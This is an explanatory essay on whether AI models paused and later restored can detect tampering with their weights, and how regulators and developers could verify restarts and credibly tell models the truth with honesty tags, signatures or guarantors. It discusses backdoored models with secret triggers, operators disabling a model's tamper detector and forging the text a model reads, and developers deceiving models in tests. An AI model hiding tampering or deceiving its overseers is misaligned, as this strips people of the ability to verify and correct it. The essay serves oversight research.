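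Reduced precision alters a model by accident, but a few studies have looked at deliberate changes to what a model believes or does. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trained hidden behaviours into models, each set off by a secret trigger, and asked the models to state their triggers. Their awareness scored at most 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. After training that rewarded them for finding the trigger, it scored between 0.54 and 1.

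Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, developed an adapter that makes a retrained model describe how its training changed it. They report accurate descriptions in two small demonstrations. But *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested a similar adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of them with a hidden behaviour, and its success rate ranged from zero to 100%. An outsider must also train the adapter and attach it to the model, so these methods do not let a restored model check itself unaided.

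In these experiments, current models rarely noticed interference without help, and fairly small changes could raise or lower how often they noticed it. This suggests that a deliberate change to the weights could remove detection altogether. The studies did not try the full equivalent of Thompson's attack, in which someone edits a model's stored weights and hides that edit from the model. Such an attack might be difficult, since the interference usually left clear traces in the activations. But the operator can question the altered model any number of times before the restart and release only a version that reports nothing wrong.

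### What "nothing wrong" is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator tampered with the model. The model has a detector that catches 95% of tampering and never raises a false alarm. These detection and false-alarm rates are similar to the best result in *Steering Awareness*, although no model has achieved them for changes to its own weights. The model reports that nothing is wrong.

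Let m be the chance that a tampered model would say this. By Bayes' rule, the chance of tampering is now:

0.1m ÷ (0.1m + 0.9)

If tampering never affects the detector, m is 5% and the result is about 0.6%. The report has been very reassuring. But if tampering sometimes disables the detector, m is larger. The effect is easier to see with 2,000 restarts, of which 200 involve tampering:

| How often tampering disables the detector | Tampered models that report nothing wrong | All models that report nothing wrong | Chance of tampering after the report |
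|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 1,810 | 0.6% |
| One time in ten | 29 | 1,829 | 1.6% |
| Half the time | 105 | 1,905 | 5.5% |
| Always | 200 | 2,000 | 10% |

In the last row, the report provides no evidence of whether a model was tampered with, because tampered and untampered models all give the same report. Even if tampering disables the detector only one time in ten, the remaining risk nearly triples.

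Which row applies depends mostly on who or what changed the model. Accidental changes, such as those from a damaged disk, aren't aimed at the detector, so they probably belong near the top of the table, provided the detector can recognise them at all. Changes made by an operator that tested its altered model before the restart belong at the bottom. Self-checks are therefore weakest against the operator, whose claims the regulator most wants to test.

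A weaker detector would tell us little even if tampering never disabled it. Opus 4.1 detected only 20% of injected concepts. If a model caught tampering at that rate, a report of nothing wrong would lower the chance of tampering only from 10% to 8.2%.

An alarm would be more informative, and it would prove tampering if the detector never raised false alarms. The Gemma model without its refusal direction detected 63.8% of injections, with a false alarm rate of 7.3%. If about 10% of checks involved tampering, only about half of the alarms would be correct, so the regulator should treat an alarm as a reason to inspect the files.

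The restored model could do the same calculation, but it would have to estimate how often tampering disables detection. That estimate would also come from its weights, so a tamperer could have changed it.

### Checks that do not rely on the model

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, counters Thompson's attack with a second, independent compiler. He compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final file is identical to the suspect compiler, the suspect compiler matches its source, unless the independent compiler contains the same trick.

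Nobody can rebuild a model's exact weights this way, so the nearest substitute is an independent copy held by a custodian. The inspector compares the two sets of files without running either model, so the altered weights cannot interfere with the comparison. Attested hardware that hashes the weights has the same advantage.

Prompts that an auditor chooses before the pause are a less reliable test, since an altered model can still answer them normally. The experiments are a reason to record activations as well. In December 2026 the auditor could store the activations that a few hundred secret prompts produce, then compare them with the restored model's. This would probably expose even a change to 8-bit precision, which Izawa and colleagues could hardly detect from the models' writing. But an auditor with that much access could more easily hash the files. Like weight fingerprints, the recorded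 activations would be most useful after a declared conversion, though the auditor would first need to know how much an honest conversion changes them.

Izawa and colleagues suggest that a model could memorise a pattern of its own normal activity and check for departures from it. This might reveal accidental damage, but a deliberate tamperer could also alter the memorised pattern, because it would be stored in the weights.

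An auditor could also test the detector itself. If the model noticed 20% of injected concepts before the pause, it should notice about 10 out of 50 at the restart. An intact detector would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of missing all 50, so a score of zero would be strong evidence that something had disabled it. A normal score would be much weaker evidence that the detector was intact, because the trained models in *Steering Awareness* noticed familiar kinds of injection and missed others. An operator might therefore leave the detector working for the auditor's concepts and disable it only for the operator's own edit.

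None of these checks lets an altered model detect the tampering itself. If an outside body finds the tampering and warns the model, the model will process the warning with its altered weights and may dismiss it. The regulator should therefore finish its checks before it releases the decryption key and lets the model start.

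## Telling a restored model the result: honesty strings and tags

Suppose the regulator finishes its checks on 1 July 2028 and everything matches. Somebody still has to tell the model. The model will receive the news as text on the operator's machines, and it has good reason to doubt it, because developers routinely test models with invented scenarios. In tests of Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic falsely told the model that it was about to go offline for good. A message about a long pause and a faithful restart could easily be another test.

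### Finnveden's three proposals

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, the analyst Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies decide in advance when they will be honest with AI systems, and then keep to that policy. He mainly has in mind AI systems with their own goals that might cooperate in return for something. He wants the policy to be easy for such an AI to understand and to trust when it matters most, while still letting researchers use false statements where safety requires them.

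Finnveden first proposes that companies never deceive an AI about deals. They would list the situations in which honest negotiation is valuable, such as paying a model to reveal its real goals, and would neither lie in those situations nor stage fake versions of them. The list includes showing a model that its developer treats AI systems well, which would presumably cover news that the developer had kept a promise to preserve it. He admits that the boundary is vague, but thinks one experiment in the *Sleeper Agents* paper crossed it, because the researchers put a model in a situation much like a deal and did not follow through when it confessed.

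The second proposal is an honesty string, a fixed sequence of characters that the company uses only when everything it tells the model is true. The company would announce the string publicly so that later models learn about it in training. It would also filter the string out of whatever users type. A user could still invent another string and claim it was the real one, so the company would have to train models to reject such claims.

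Finnveden's third proposal is that the company later try to compensate an AI that harmed its own interests by helping people, especially if someone had deceived it. A model that believed this could accept a doubtful statement, because it would expect compensation if the statement turned out to be false. To work out what it owed, the company would have to keep the model's weights and ideally its prompts and context, which is another reason to preserve a model properly.

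None of this works unless the model believes that the policy exists. Finnveden hopes that years of public discussion would be hard to fake in training data, and suggests that a model could also look for it online. But he notes that a determined attacker could keep pausing the model while it browsed and forge each page it requested. The model would not notice these pauses, just as it would not notice one lasting 547 days.

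### Whether a model can check cryptography unaided

Replacing the honesty string with a digital signature would probably gain little. The model would learn a public key in training and trust only messages signed with the matching private key. Finnveden knows of no cryptographic scheme that a language model could check in its own forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces one token, so the model would need an outside tool. He guesses that guaranteeing an untampered tool is about as hard as guaranteeing that the company filters out the honesty string.

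Theory partly supports his argument. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey from 2026, reports that nearly all known results limit models that write no intermediate steps to a class of problems called TC0, roughly those that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. The survey adds that written reasoning takes models beyond this class, and that with unlimited reasoning they can in principle simulate any computer. But *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cautions that such results do not show that models learn to use the extra steps well. The results also do not prove that a forward pass could never check a signature, since a large enough network might handle signatures of one fixed length. However, training would have to find exactly the right calculation, because one that was almost right would be useless.

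A model checking a signature through written reasoning would still have to do a great deal of arithmetic. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 made no mistakes when multiplying numbers of up to nine digits. Checking an RSA signature with a 2,048-bit key usually takes 17 multiplications of 617-digit numbers. Long multiplication would take about 6.5 million single-digit multiplications, not counting the division that follows each of the 17 products. A model that wrote one token for each single-digit multiplication would fill a million-token context window six times.

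Checking a hash is more realistic. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) mentions that a company could keep its honesty string secret and publish only the digest. The model would hash the string it received and compare the results. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) uses MD5, an old hash function, as a test of long calculations. Hashing one short input takes 196 steps, and in that test tools do the arithmetic while the model calls them in order and keeps track of the numbers. If a model got each step right 99% of the time, it would finish without a mistake only 14% of the time. At 99.9%, it would do so 82% of the time. Mistakes would almost always make the model reject a genuine string rather than accept a false one, so it could try again.

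This could protect a model against a lying user, but not against the operator, whose machines store each step the model writes and feed it back. The operator can make a false string pass just by replacing the last line of the calculation with the published digest. The operator also learns the secret string the first time anyone uses it, and can attach it to any later message.

A model might detect altered text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, collected questions on which a model always gave the same preference, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster games. They then inserted text supporting the other choice into its reasoning, its answer or an earlier reply. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted text, it detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their location, and raised no false alarms.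 With the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

That is much better than chance, but the model relied mainly on differences in style, which a changed digit would not show. The operator can also alter more than text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that overwriting some of Llama 3.1 70B's stored intermediate results made it miss an insertion it had previously caught. Finnveden may be too pessimistic about what a model can calculate, but his conclusion holds for a restart, because the model has to rely on the operator's machines whether it uses a tool or its own written reasoning.

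### Forethought's draft policy

On 6 May 2026 the research organisation Forethought published a sample policy, based on Finnveden's ideas, for an imaginary company called MAGMA. The writers call it a rough note written in a few days. The policy replaces the single honesty string with a pair of honesty tags, one before a statement and one after. MAGMA promises not to lie intentionally between the tags, and to use them rarely, when a model might otherwise disbelieve something important.

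MAGMA would first have to teach its models what the tags mean. It would include the policy in their early training data, along with internal messages and records of how staff had used the tags, and would not remove examples of violations. Later training would teach each model to tell the exact tags from close imitations, such as ones with different spacing or capitals.

Only designated administrators could use the tags. Filters would remove the tags and similar strings from users' messages and internal tools. MAGMA would log every authorised use and every unauthorised one it discovered. A compliance officer would review the log each quarter and publish a report. Staff could expose violations without punishment. In a footnote, Forethought suggests MAGMA could also sign a contract to pay penalties if it broke the policy.

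The draft makes two exceptions for false statements between tags. They may appear in early training data, because people will discuss the tags online and some of what they write will be wrong. MAGMA may also test a model with false tagged statements if the model has to withstand every possible input and the company cannot filter the tags. It must then train that model not to treat the tags as a sign of truth.

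MAGMA would keep the weights of every model it deployed, unless the model asked otherwise. It would also keep the prompts and context from experiments that deceived a model. It could then compensate the model in the state in which it made its decision, though the compensation is only an intention. Forethought would also like MAGMA to be able to delete the weights quickly if an AI takeover were imminent, and Häggström would probably welcome that exception.

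No laboratory appears to have adopted such a policy. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes it as a proposal by Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton. Anthropic's earlier promise to keep its models' weights overlaps with one part of the draft.

### A tagged message after eighteen months

Forethought did not write its draft for restarts, so applying it to them is untested. A hypothetical operator wants to tell its model, "You were paused for eighteen months and restored unchanged."

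According to the custody log, that sentence would be false, because the operator used the model and changed its chat template during the pause. An honest message would be longer:

> It is 1 July 2028. The operator stored your weights on 1 January 2027. An inspector from the regulator found today that every weight file matches the digest an auditor recorded in December 2026. The operator ran you for six hours on 8 March 2027 and replaced your chat template on 20 June 2028. The regulator found no other use or change, but it cannot rule out secret use of a copy.

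The operator should state in the message who checked what, because the draft bans only intentional falsehoods. An operator that overlooked a damaged file could write "restored unchanged" between the tags without breaking its policy.

The model must also have learned the tags before the auditor recorded its digest in December 2026. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired before Forethought published its draft, would have no reason to treat them as special. Anthropic could explain the tags in a prompt, but the explanation would also be unverified text. Training the model to recognise them would change the preserved weights.

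The draft gives control of the tags to the operator's own staff, which is a weakness when the operator is under suspicion. A regulator could ask to control them instead. Tretyakov's *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* describes software that checks a signature before any text enters a model's context. If such software ran in attested hardware and let tags through only with the regulator's signature, the regulator would know that the model had received the approved message. The model's only information about the tags would still come from its training.

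The quarterly review would not help at first, because an officer might not examine the message until October 2028, after the model had been acting on it for three months.

### Outside guarantors

A model might put more trust in people who can sue the operator for breaking its word. AI systems cannot sign contracts or sue, but *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a workaround, which Cleo Nardo credits to Professor Gabriel Weil. The company signs ordinary contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the company, and the company agrees to pay that person if the AI has behaved as required. A court can enforce the contract because both sides owe something.

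No court would enforce the trusted people's promise to spend the money as the AI asks, so the AI would want several of them, preferably in different countries. One reader suggested that an escrow agent hold the money and the trusted people only judge whether the AI had earned it, so that they would not be tempted to keep it.

For a restart, the operator could agree to pay five such people if it had not restarted the model by 1 July 2028, or if the regulator found an undeclared change. The five people would have the right to sue if the operator broke its promise. The model would have to say before the pause how it wanted them to spend the money, because it couldn't tell them later if the operator never restarted it.

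Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a foundation instead. Schemers are AI systems that secretly work against their developers, and early ones are too weak to have much chance of taking over. The company would donate money on behalf of a particular AI, and trustees would represent that AI's interests within legal and safety limits. They would keep most of the money invested until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would then mainly have to trust the foundation rather than the company. But existing law is not designed to bind trustees to an AI's interests, so the arrangement would depend heavily on choosing the right trustees.

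The foundation's most useful contribution to a long pause would be making sure that someone stored the AI's weights and important conversations. It could hold the right to claim the custodian's copy, hire its own auditor, and replace trustees who died or lost interest. Weil's scheme is simpler to set up and may be enough for eighteen months, but a foundation looks better for thirty years.

Neither arrangement lets the model communicate privately with its guarantors, because a trustee's message would still pass through the operator's machines. Faking a long conversation with a trustee would be harder, though, if the operator had deployed the model loosely.

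### Objections and replies

An operator could retrain the model during the pause to trust a false tag. MAGMA promises not to do this, but a dishonest company would break that promise along with the others. The model might not notice the change, since tampering can also disable its self-checks. The regulator would detect the change by comparing digests, as long as the tag was genuine when the auditor recorded the digest. The auditor should therefore test how the model responds to real and imitation tags before the pause.

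Past deception is harder to undo, because models can learn from their training data that researchers have lied to earlier ones. Tags help separate real messages from tests. Suppose copies of a model read 1,000 messages about a long pause, 900 in invented scenarios and 100 after real restarts. Without tags, a message has a 10% chance of being true. If the operator tags every real message and accidentally tags 1% of the false ones, 109 messages are tagged, and about 92% of those are true. These figures are invented, and they assume the operator is trying to be honest.

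A record of kept promises would help too. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers from Redwood Research and Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, and in some cases also offered to donate to causes of its choice. The model took the deals it was offered over 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the promised $4,000. Finnveden approves of them keeping their promise, but notes that the original prompt contained false statements about Anthropic's training. He would have added a note telling the model exactly which promises it could rely on.

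Honesty rules may also interfere with safety tests. Forethought admits that a model that always has the honesty policy in mind is harder to test in scenarios where it should not realise it is an AI. Finnveden replies that companies can still present models with fake opportunities to seize power, and that one model will rarely need both credible messages and tests with every possible lie. A restarted model may need both. If the operator paused it because it was dangerous, the regulator may want to test it with every possible lie, including false tagged messages. The operator would then have to teach the model to distrust the tags, which would change its weights and leave the operator unable to use the tags to tell it about the change.

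Some people object to credible promises altogether. One reader of Nardo's proposal worried that they would also make blackmail more credible and give a manipulative AI more ways to influence people. Finnveden thinks people should avoid making any threats against AI systems, but a rule against threats would not bind everyone who could make them. A tagged report of what the regulator found carries less of this risk than a deal, because it doesn't require anything from the model.

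Finally, present models may not care whether anyone preserved them. In the Claude 3 Opus experiment, the money changed the model's behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Anthropic's model welfare lead did. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that deals can work with AI systems that have no inner experience, as long as the systems act as if they can make deals. Even a model with no stake in its own preservation would need to know the date and what had changed. Otherwise, it might dismiss real news from 2028 the way Gemini dismissed real news from 2025.
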